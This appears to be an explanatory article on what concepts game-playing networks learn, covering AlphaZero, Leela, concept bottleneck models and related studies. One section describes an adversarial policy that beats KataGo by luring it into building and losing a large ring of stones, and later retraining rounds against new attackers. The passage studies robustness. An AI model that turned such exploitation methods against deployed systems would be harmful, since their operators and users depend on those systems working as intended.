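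The concepts arrived in a recognisable order. Most probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. To see which concepts mattered to the network's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts its output from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is the score for one concept, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a knight 0.6, and b is zero. A player who is a knight ahead but a pawn behind then gets tanh(0.6 − 0.2), or about 0.38.

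When the researchers used a formula to predict the network's judgement from only the number of each type of piece, the formula's weights settled close to the values beginners learn from books. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material (the total value of a player's pieces) began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. A formula like this can show that the concepts predict the network's judgement, but not that they cause it.

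Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reached a similar view by looking at 100 games between each pair of successive versions, before he saw any of these measurements. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, and that the version at 32,000 steps understood material well but misjudged attacks on the king. He thought the versions at 64,000 and 128,000 steps each judged these attacks better than the one before.

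These results are evidence against the idea that networks share our concepts only because they learn from our data. They also fit Wentworth's hypothesis that different learners arrive at the same summaries, since how exposed Black's king is doesn't depend on who is evaluating the position. But the positions came from human games, so the tests would have missed a concept that matters mainly in positions people rarely reach.

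### Where the familiar concepts stopped fitting

Several concepts about pawns were hard or impossible to read with the probes. This may be a fault of the method, because the probes could use only a small share of the activations, and information about pawns may be spread across the board.

Another difference appeared only as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's threat score first became easier to predict from the network's activations, then harder. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may value pieces and threats differently from Stockfish, or its later layers may no longer store the information in a form that a linear probe can read.

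The largest errors had a clearer cause. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off, there were 12 in which it rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Most were halfway through an exchange of queens, with White's already captured. Stockfish's formula can ignore the pending capture because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network has to represent that a capture is available. The probe appears to have found AlphaZero's own measure of a good position, which largely agrees with Stockfish's but differs in positions like these.

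AlphaZero also narrowed its choice of first moves as it trained, whereas human players broadened theirs over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves in bits, with a maximum of log₂ 20, or 4.32, when all 20 possible moves are equally likely. AlphaZero started at that maximum and narrowed to about 3 bits or a little less. In recorded human games from before 1800, nearly everyone started by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the variety was only 0.33 bits. It had grown to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. The levels are not directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training adds random variation to its moves.

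The Ruy Lopez, a common opening, shows how a machine and human experts can disagree without either lacking a concept. Black can reply with the Berlin defence or with a small pawn move. Players had long known the Berlin but underrated it, thinking it slightly worse until Kramnik championed it at the top level. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two favoured the pawn move almost as strongly. This split suggests that the two replies are about equally good, and that chance in training decided which one each network preferred.

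### Searching for unfamiliar concepts

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) is the journal version of the 2023 study described in the first section. In it, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in M−H, which machines have and people lack. They had no labelled examples, so they used AlphaZero's own choices.

When AlphaZero searches a position, it ends up preferring one continuation, a sequence of moves by both sides, and rejecting others. The researchers assumed that a good plan has a reason behind it, and that the reason would appear as a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a vector v that gives the chosen line a higher score than a rejected line at every step:

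minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the chosen and the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries. Making that sum small pushes most entries to zero, which matches the idea that a concept leaves out whatever is irrelevant. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as it stands, so in practice the chosen line has to win by some margin.

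For example, imagine a layer with three activations and a line of two steps:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |

If the margin is 1, the vector (0, 1, 1) works because it scores the chosen line exactly 1 higher at both steps. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also works, and the method picks it because its size is 0.5, compared with 2 for the first vector. Choosing it amounts to claiming that the first activation represents the reason for the plan.

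For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality so that the chosen line scores lower. They also compare the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points, which reduces the chance of finding a vector that works only by accident. If AlphaZero rated two lines about equally, they leave the pair out, since there may be no reason behind the choice.

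Even with these precautions, finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. In the network that McGrath and colleagues studied, each of the main layers has 16,384 activations, while a line of play supplies at most a few hundred comparisons. Because there are far more numbers to adjust than conditions to meet, some vector will nearly always fit. The method therefore depends on the next step, in which the researchers discarded most of the vectors.

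### Which candidates survived

The researchers first tested whether each candidate could be taught. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line satisfies the same conditions. They showed these to another AI program that had not already learned the concept and checked whether they helped it improve faster on similar positions. A random vector's prototypes should not help, because the positions have nothing useful in common. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, this test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

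They then tested novelty by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games through AlphaZero's network and checking which set of activations was better for rebuilding the concept's vector. Suppose that activations from human games vary only along the first of two axes, while those from AlphaZero's games vary along both. A concept with the vector (0.6, 0.8) can be rebuilt completely from AlphaZero's games but only as (0.6, 0) from human games, so it would count as novel. This test removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the teaching test and about 17 would pass both.

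The researchers also had more general evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. They took 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and human games, and calculated the rank of the network's activations, the number of independent directions among them. For example, the lists (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. At layer 19, near the end of the network's main body, the preprint gives a rank of 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 percent. The rank was also higher for AlphaZero's games in the layer that helps to choose moves. In the raw input, the rank was higher for human games, so the difference at layer 19 does not arise simply because AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions.

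The researchers offer higher rank only as an informal sign of more concepts. A faint direction adds as much to the rank as an important one, so a few odd positions could raise it without any new strategic idea. AlphaZero's network also learned from its own games, so it may just make finer distinctions among the kinds of position it saw most often.

### A move that looks like a retreat

In one of the prototypes for a surviving concept, White has a queen and two rooks near Black's king, which has lost some of its protection. Schut and colleagues expect most chess players to capture on the edge of the board with a rook and continue the attack, since trapping the king wins the game.

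AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its own first row, on the other side of the board from Black's king. The plan is to bring its other pieces over as well and make progress there. This looks wrong to a trained player because it takes pressure off the king and is slow, giving Black several moves to organise a defence. Yet according to the researchers, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

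The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and say such concepts are hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. They therefore taught with examples, because a grandmaster who has seen several positions of the same kind might pick up what they share even if nobody can state it.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four leading grandmasters took part, including current and former world champions. They first tried to find the best moves in puzzles built from the prototypes, then studied puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried to solve more puzzles without help. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

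Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages. This table gives the corresponding counts, assuming the puzzles were split equally among the three phases, with 12 per phase for three of the grandmasters and 16 for the fourth.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
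| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. If each answer is treated as independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 percent of the time. Much of the gain comes from the first grandmaster, who began at zero. The other three went from 13 to 19 correct answers out of 40, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

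Even after teaching, the grandmasters missed 28 of the 52 puzzles, and only one of the four solved more than half. The journal version cautiously concludes that the results "suggest an improvement". It also reports that the grandmasters' comments showed that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The comments are useful evidence beyond the scores, because a player who can explain why a quiet move works has learned more than one who guessed it.

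### Did they learn a concept?

The scores could have risen for several reasons besides chance or learning a new concept. The study describes no comparison group, such as grandmasters who solved the same puzzles without seeing solutions in between, or who studied ordinary strong moves. Without one, we can't separate the effect of learning a concept from the effect of practice. The researchers also did not make sure that the puzzles before and after teaching were equally hard. If the later ones were easier, scores would have risen without any learning. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have dealt with this.

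The grandmasters may also have learned a pattern in the puzzles rather than a chess concept. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero ignores the obvious attack, a player has good reason to distrust the obvious attack in the next dozen. This would raise the player's score without teaching them when to ignore the attack. A fair test would include positions where the natural move is best, to see whether players had learned to tell the two kinds apart.

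The study scored the grandmasters on whether they found AlphaZero's move, so it could mark a good answer wrong in positions where two moves are about equally good. The four networks split evenly over the Ruy Lopez, for example, so a move that matched one network's choice would have been wrong by another's. AlphaZero's move is still usually a good guide, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, and in the example above the alternatives apparently gave away White's advantage.

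The evidence that the concepts were new is even more indirect. The novelty test relied on AlphaZero's representations of both its own games and human games, so it did not directly measure what grandmasters know. A player may know an idea but rarely use it, either because the chance seldom arises or because the idea is risky in practice. The idea would then be rare in human games and could pass as novel. The candidates also came from lines that AlphaZero had chosen, which probably made them easier to rebuild from its own games than from human ones. This may partly explain why nearly three quarters of the teachable candidates passed.

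The grandmasters' first attempts do provide some independent evidence. They found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles, even though they are among the best players in the world and knowing that a position is a puzzle is itself a hint. Something in these positions was unfamiliar to them or went against their judgement, but we can't tell which from the low scores.

### New concepts or new weights?

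Schut and colleagues suggest an explanation that requires few or no new basic concepts. They found that the discovered concepts often combine familiar chess concepts and apply them in ways that depart from traditional principles. They conjecture that people learn to expect certain concepts to matter in certain kinds of position, as when a grandmaster sees a weakened king and thinks first of attacking, whereas AlphaZero developed its own links between positions and concepts from scratch.

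Suppose two players judge plans by only two familiar qualities, pressure on the enemy king and how well the pieces are placed. In the position above, both might score the attack 8 for pressure and 3 for placement, and the regrouping plan 2 and 9. One player gives pressure a weight of 0.7 and placement 0.3, which rates the attack at 6.5 and the regrouping at 4.1. The other reverses the weights and rates the attack at 4.5 and the regrouping at 6.9, so they choose opposite plans even though they use the same concepts.

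The method for finding concepts would still return a vector in this case, because some direction would separate the regrouping line from the attack. That vector could be a blend of two qualities that every club player knows. Whether the blend counts as a new concept depends partly on the definition. If AlphaZero uses it as a unit across many positions, it is a model-native concept, but it is much closer to a familiar concept with a different boundary than to one people have never had.

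Another reason the preprint offers for the disagreement is that AlphaZero and people judge moves by different standards. AlphaZero is trained to evaluate positions accurately on the assumption that both sides play perfectly. Grandmasters play against people who get tired, run short of time, and may well collapse under an attack that a perfect defender would survive. A grandmaster might therefore understand the regrouping plan and still choose the attack. In that case, teaching would change the grandmaster's answer by making clear that the goal of the puzzle is to find the best move against perfect play.

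Researchers could test the explanation based on weights directly by fitting a model to the positions behind one discovered concept. The model would predict AlphaZero's choices using only human-defined concepts, such as king safety and mobility, with weights that vary by type of position. If it predicted AlphaZero's choices on new positions about as well as the discovered vector did, there would be no need to suppose that the grandmasters had lacked a concept. If it consistently failed where the vector succeeded, that would be much stronger evidence for a concept in M−H than the puzzle scores are.

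## Do other game-playing networks move away from human concepts?

Late in AlphaZero's training, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the network's later layers. If strong play generally pulls networks away from human concepts, other game programs should show the same change. One study concludes that another chess network does move away from human concepts. Results for the chess program Leela and several Go programs are more mixed.

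### Do human concepts fade in later layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess without search. Its input is a position written as a line of text, followed by a possible move, and its 18 layers turn this into a probability for the move. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but is much worse at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces so that memorised openings no longer help.

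The researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away. They took ordinary positions from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled, and had strong players label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. They used three kinds of probe. The first was a vector chosen to score positions with a concept higher than positions without it, much as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. The second was a standard linear probe. Both read only the activations where the move appears in the text, while the third, a small neural network, read the activations for the whole text.

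The linear probe was right 70 to 85 percent of the time in layers 2 and 5, but only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15. If half the positions had the concept, guessing would score 50 percent. Scores also fell when the researchers fitted probes to ordinary positions and tested them on Chess960. The table gives results for knight outposts.

| Probe | Fitted and tested on ordinary chess | Fitted on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
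|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Linear | 79.6% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| Neural | 62.3% | 53.1% | 56.0% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's early layers represent chess as people do, that its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", and that it relies more on memorised patterns than on general concepts.

The evidence from Chess960 is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It describes a fall of 10 to 20 percent, but across all six concepts and three probes, scores fall by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. The samples are also small. If a test used 40 positions with a concept and 40 without, chance alone would often move a score near 72 percent by about five points. A probe trained on Chess960 itself has only about 32 examples of each concept from which to set more than 1,000 weights, so a low score may only mean that it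 had too little training data.

The neural probe's results give another reason to suspect the probes. It can do everything the linear probe does by putting all its weight on the activations at the move and ignoring the rest of the text. Yet it scored 17 points lower on knight outposts in ordinary chess. The activations contained the information, so the gap must have come from how the researchers fitted the neural probe. Some of the low scores in layer 15 could have the same cause.

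Even if the concepts do fade, the later layers don't necessarily contain anything alien. By layer 15, the network is close to producing a probability for one move, and the reasons for the move may no longer matter. The layer could therefore lose human concepts without replacing them with unfamiliar ones. To show that a layer represents chess in an alien way, researchers would have to find what it represents instead.

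The high scores in the early layers are also ambiguous. The probes read activations at the move's position in the text, so they could recognise a kingside pawn advance partly from the move's name. McGrath and colleagues tested for this problem in AlphaZero by also probing the raw input and an untrained network, but Lomasov and colleagues report no such baseline. Human concepts also do not always peak in the early layers of chess networks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that AlphaZero represented the advantage of having both bishops most clearly in its middle to late layers.

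### What Leela's last layers do

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open chess program that learns from self-play, as AlphaZero did. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined one of its networks, which has 15 layers and a separate list of activations for each square. They worked out which move the network would choose if it skipped all the layers after a given one. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the 11-layer version had a rating of 1,082, the 14-layer version 1,670, and the full network 2,268. Much of the playing strength therefore appears in the last few layers, where a non-human way of judging positions would matter most.

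Sometimes the last layers led the network to choose a worse move. The researchers collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the full network did not. In 87.3 percent of these "forgotten" puzzles, the solution involved giving up material. In 68.3 percent, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

To describe the change in human terms, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer's preferred moves would alter a chess concept, using Stockfish's hand-written scores. For layer ℓ, the measure is

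Σ π_ℓ(m)[c(s′) − c(s)],

where the sum runs over the legal moves m, π_ℓ(m) is the probability the layer gives a move, and c(s) and c(s′) are the concept's scores before and after it. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the score for the player's own king safety by 40 and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores −25, while one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.

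Early and middle layers favoured moves that attacked the opponent. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered the next-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing those threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, while steering in random directions had much less effect.

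These results suggest that a preference for safe play overrides solutions the network has already found. The steering result may overstate the role of this preference, because making the network more aggressive also let it solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so more aggression could help even where caution wasn't the original problem. The measure also covers only concepts that Stockfish's programmers had already named. Still, at least part of what the last layers do is easy to describe as too much caution, a fault a chess coach might find in a student.

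The network also does something like calculating ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) builds on work by Jenner and others that found signs of this in Leela. Cruz replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for squares where pieces would land two or more moves later often affected the network's choice. Information about future moves grew weaker with distance but remained detectable up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. In puzzles with two good lines of play, altering the activations for a later square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other.

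Chess players also compare lines of play in this way, though Cruz says his methods can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. His probes also support a more ordinary explanation of why concepts fade. They generally predicted future moves better with each layer, then much worse at the last one. Cruz attributes the drop to the fact that the network has to output the next move and makes little use of later ones.

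### Looking inside Leela without labels

All these methods start from something people chose to look for. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead broke another Leela network into features learned without labels. Their two methods, both related to sparse autoencoders, imitate the network's components with a few active features at a time. Three chess players rated the features' consistency from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.2 and 3.7, compared with 2.1 for the network's individual units.

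The researchers also wrote rules for some features and checked them by computer. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. A feature for the opponent's knights scored 100 percent on both. Another had perfect precision because it was active only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king, but its recall was just 8.6 percent. That label is far too broad, and the study doesn't say what distinguishes the squares the feature picks out. Several features for tactics had the same problem. Lin and colleagues think the network often divides a human category into finer ones.

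Their most detailed example is a position where White's queen can checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and preferred a different check. When the researchers removed a white pawn near White's own king, which had no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7 percent. Switching off the feature that detected this pawn raised it to 90.6 percent. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. This fits the findings of Sandmann and colleagues, and is another case where a network seems to use familiar concepts but weigh them in unfamiliar ways.

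It's unclear how much of the network people can describe. Lin and colleagues present selected interpretable features, and say that others remain hard to interpret or don't match any predefined concept. Some of these may reflect errors in how the method imitates the network, and others may be model-native concepts.

### The ring that Go programs misjudge

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging whether a group is alive, meaning that the opponent can't capture it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, badly misjudges whether one kind of group is alive.

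"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an opponent trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo searched enough to play far better than any person, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo simulated 10 million continuations before each move. Yet it loses to human amateurs, who don't fall for the trick. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99 percent confidence that it would win, and it often changed its estimate only one move before losing the ring.

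Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that such programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, a feature that amateurs easily learn. That would put the concept of a ring in H−M, the set of concepts that people have and machines lack. But Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activations were similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. This suggests that a probe might detect the ring, even though KataGo misjudges whether it is alive.

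KataGo's developer suggested that the network evaluates groups by a local method that fails on large ones. For example, each stone might pass its neighbours a signal about nearby safety. In a ring, that signal could travel all the way round and be counted again as new evidence. The network's concept of a living group would then match the human one on almost every group that arises in normal play but differ on rings, and those rare disagreements decide games.

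KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The retrained program defended well against the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that used a larger, longer ring to beat a May 2024 version in 56 percent of games. They then alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. A new attacker still won 81 percent of games against the final defender when the defender used a moderate amount of search, but only 4 percent when it searched eight times as much.

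People find all these rings about equally easy to handle. The programs appeared to learn each variant without learning the general idea, although Tseng and colleagues think that much more varied training might work. They also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An attacker still beat it in 78 percent of games. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may seldom face a strategy that exploits its mistake. Self-play gave AlphaZero many familiar chess concepts without human games, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that a program will acquire every concept people find easy.

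### What Go players learned from machines

People have also learned from Go programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its famous move 37. If such moves came from ideas that people lacked, human play might change once players could study them.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. Players' decisions improved after such programs appeared, and the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, describes earlier research on Go by Choi and others, who found that move quality was fairly stable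 until a free program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players.

According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in Korea serving in the army without access to the programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This supports the view that access caused the improvement.

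But new moves are not necessarily evidence of new concepts. Players may have memorised what a program recommends, especially in the opening. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that innovation in openings increased between 2018 and 2021. *Hybrid social learning* describes research in which people's moves matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often from 2017. Play could therefore become both less like past play and more like the machine's. Because a program also judged the quality of the moves, copying a similar program would count as improvement whether or not the player understood why the move was good.

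The ring attack is a clearer case of people learning an idea from a machine. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an enormous advantage. Other people used the attack against several other programs, so they had learned something more general than a sequence of moves. But the attack exploits a weakness in the programs, so it would be of little use against a human opponent.

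## How can one tell that a list of human concepts is incomplete?

Searches that start from human labels miss any concept that nobody labelled, but a poor match between the labels and a network can be a sign that some labels are missing. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tested 512 units of a network that recognises scenes. People had marked where each concept appeared in a set of photographs. For each unit, an algorithm then looked for the formula of up to three concepts, such as "a white cat, or a dog", that best matched the places where the unit was active.

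For the units' strongest activations, the overlap between a unit and its best formula averaged only 7 percent of the area covered by one or both. The list may have lacked the right concepts, but some units may also respond to more unrelated things than three concepts can cover. Researchers can test a list more directly by building a network that has to use it.

### Building a network around a list

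A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and gives each listed concept a score between 0 and 1. The label predictor then works out the answer, such as the species, from those scores alone. In the most common method, training minimises

task error + λ × concept error,

where λ sets how much it matters that the scores match the human labels. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a radiologist who tells such a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. The model replaces its own score with the radiologist's and may change its answer.

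A list is complete for a task if someone who knows which listed concepts are present can learn nothing more about the answer from the input. In symbols, I(Y;X|C) = 0, where Y is the answer, X the input and C the listed concepts.

Suppose a model has to tell gulls, terns and crows apart, all equally common, and the only listed concept is "white", which applies to gulls and terns. There are log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of uncertainty about the species. Knowing whether the bird is white removes 0.92 bits. The other 0.67 bits are uncertainty about whether a white bird is a gull or a tern, which the list cannot resolve, so a model that uses only this concept can be right at most two thirds of the time.

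Espinosa Zarlenga measured this effect on photographs of 200 bird species, for which 112 concepts form a complete list. A model restricted to 22 of these concepts, from a random quarter of the concept groups, identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A model that could also pass 500 unlabelled numbers to its label predictor identified 73.3 percent. Poor concept scores can't explain the whole gap, because the restricted model still did worse when it received the correct value of every listed concept and the other model received only some of them.

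Low accuracy doesn't prove that a concept is missing, though. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that a label predictor of the wrong form produces the same symptoms as a missing concept. In Othello, for example, "mine or theirs" and "whose turn it is" together determine the colour of a disc. But a label predictor that can only add weighted scores can't work out the colour from them, for the reason given in the second section, so the model would fail even though the list was complete.

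### When the missing information leaks

High accuracy doesn't prove that the list is complete either, because training can encode the missing information in the concept scores. In the gull and tern example, suppose λ is 1 and both errors are the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the model gives every white bird a score of 1, its concept error is zero, but it has to guess between gull and tern, so its label error is ln 2, or 0.69, per white bird. If it instead gives gulls 0.95 and terns 0.75, the concept error averages 0.17, and the label predictor can learn that 0.95 means gull and 0.75 means tern. The total error falls from 0.69 to about 0.17, so training favours the scores that distinguish gulls from terns.

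Researchers call this *leakage*. Both scores still round to "white", so the model's concept accuracy is perfect. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that the scores no longer give the probability that the concept is present. Someone reading 0.75 would think the model was unsure whether the tern was white.

The scores in this example carry 1.58 bits about the species, while the true concept carries 0.92. The extra 0.67 bits are the information the list left out, so leakage is a sign of incompleteness. In real models, researchers can only estimate these quantities. A rougher check is to round the scores to 0 or 1 before the label predictor sees them, as some bottleneck models do. A large fall in accuracy suggests leakage, although rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concept.

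A label predictor trained on the true concept labels, separately from the concept predictor, can't learn a code. Espinosa Zarlenga's restricted model was trained this way. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* argues that models with automatically generated concepts can leak too, because their scores come from a larger network that holds much more information.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists are nearly always incomplete, though most researchers in this area want to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the list lacks while the information about each listed concept stays where a person can correct it. To encourage this, he added a training term that measures the error when every concept score is set to its true value. The model with 500 extra numbers then responded well to corrections. An average of 4.3 of its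 five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched the restricted model's. The overlap was 4.5 between two restricted models trained from different random starts, and only 2.0 for a model without the extra term.

This is good evidence that the model still uses the listed concepts in the expected way. It doesn't show what the other 500 numbers represent, though they probably account for most of the 26-percentage-point gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a restricted model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its answers either, and is less accurate. That is a good reason to use the side channel in practice, but someone trying to improve the list learns only that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

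### A hidden concept that makes the others clash

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for a more specific sign. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects to get further from one pole whenever they get closer to the other.

On the surface of a round Earth of radius 1, moving closer to one pole means moving farther from the other, because the distances to the two poles add up to π. But a traveller who goes down to depth d is on a smaller sphere of radius 1 − d. Measured along that sphere, the two distances add up to π(1 − d), so both can shrink at once. Someone without the concept of depth would be baffled that the traveller could get closer to both poles.

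To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues look at the signs of the covariances among three concepts. The distance to the North Pole tends to fall as the distance to the South Pole rises, and both tend to fall as depth increases, so all three covariances are negative. It is then impossible to give each concept a + or − sign so that concepts that rise together have the same sign and concepts that move in opposite directions have different signs. If the North Pole distance is + and the South Pole distance is −, depth has to differ from both, but there are only two signs.

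The general rule comes from multiplying the pairs. For any signs s₁, s₂ and s₃,

(s₁s₂)(s₂s₃)(s₁s₃) = s₁²s₂²s₃² = 1,

so a consistent assignment requires the product of the three relationships to be positive. Three negatives multiply to a negative, and so do two positives and a negative. Parisini and colleagues call such a triple *frustrated*, a term from the physics of magnets.

A frustrated triple shows only that the three quantities can't all be different measures of one underlying scale. It is logically consistent. For example, spending on rent, food and holidays from a fixed budget can have three negative covariances, because more of one leaves less for the others. A frustrated triple indicates an incomplete list only if the third concept is missing from the list and matters for the task. The test also can't detect a missing concept, however important, if it is unrelated to the listed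 ones or fits their existing relationships.

### Why similarity has to depend on the task

For a real network, Parisini and colleagues replace covariances with similarities between directions in the activations. The known concepts' directions come from a concept bottleneck model, and candidates for hidden concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without labels. But two directions can look alike, or opposite, because of differences that have no effect on the answer. The researchers therefore weight the comparison by Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the activations changes the predicted probabilities. They train a separate network with no bottleneck to predict the answer, and for activations a they calculate

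F(a) = p(1 − p)ggᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and g lists how strongly each activation pushes the prediction towards "yes". The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so uncertain cases count most. The researchers average F over cases where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The similarity of directions q and d is then qᵀFd, divided by the lengths of q and d measured in the same way.

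For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary similarity of (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. If only the first activation affects the answer, their weighted similarity is +1, because moving along either direction has the same effect on the prediction.

For each pair of known concepts, the frustration score uses the autoencoder direction that clashes with them most. If the two concepts have a similarity of −0.5 to each other, and similarities of −0.8 and −0.7 to the autoencoder direction, the triple is frustrated and the score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If no direction clashes with the pair, the score is zero.

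Parisini and colleagues tested the method on 50 simulated versions of a round world and 50 of a flat one, where depth doesn't change the distances to the poles. The task was to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance of a fixed point. The weighted score averaged 0.198 in the round world and 0.126 in the flat one, a significant difference (p = 0.0054). The difference in the unweighted score was not significant (p = 0.118). They tried five ranges for p and chose the one that gave the strongest result, though they report similar results for the others.

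The simulation doesn't quite match the story, however, because it places treasures evenly at every depth down to the centre of the Earth. Depth varies so much over that range that the two pole distances tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance is 2/3 − π²/16, or about +0.05, so the simulated world does not have three negative covariances. The weighted score differs between the two worlds, but it's unclear whether the pattern that the traveller illustrates causes the difference.

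### What the method assumes

The theory assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction, that concepts follow a joint normal distribution, and that the answer depends on a weighted sum of them plus noise. Under these assumptions, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that anyone could reach using only the known concepts:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/N).

S is the variance in the weighted sum that the known concepts can predict, and N is the variance that they can't. If S and N are equal, the limit is 75 percent.

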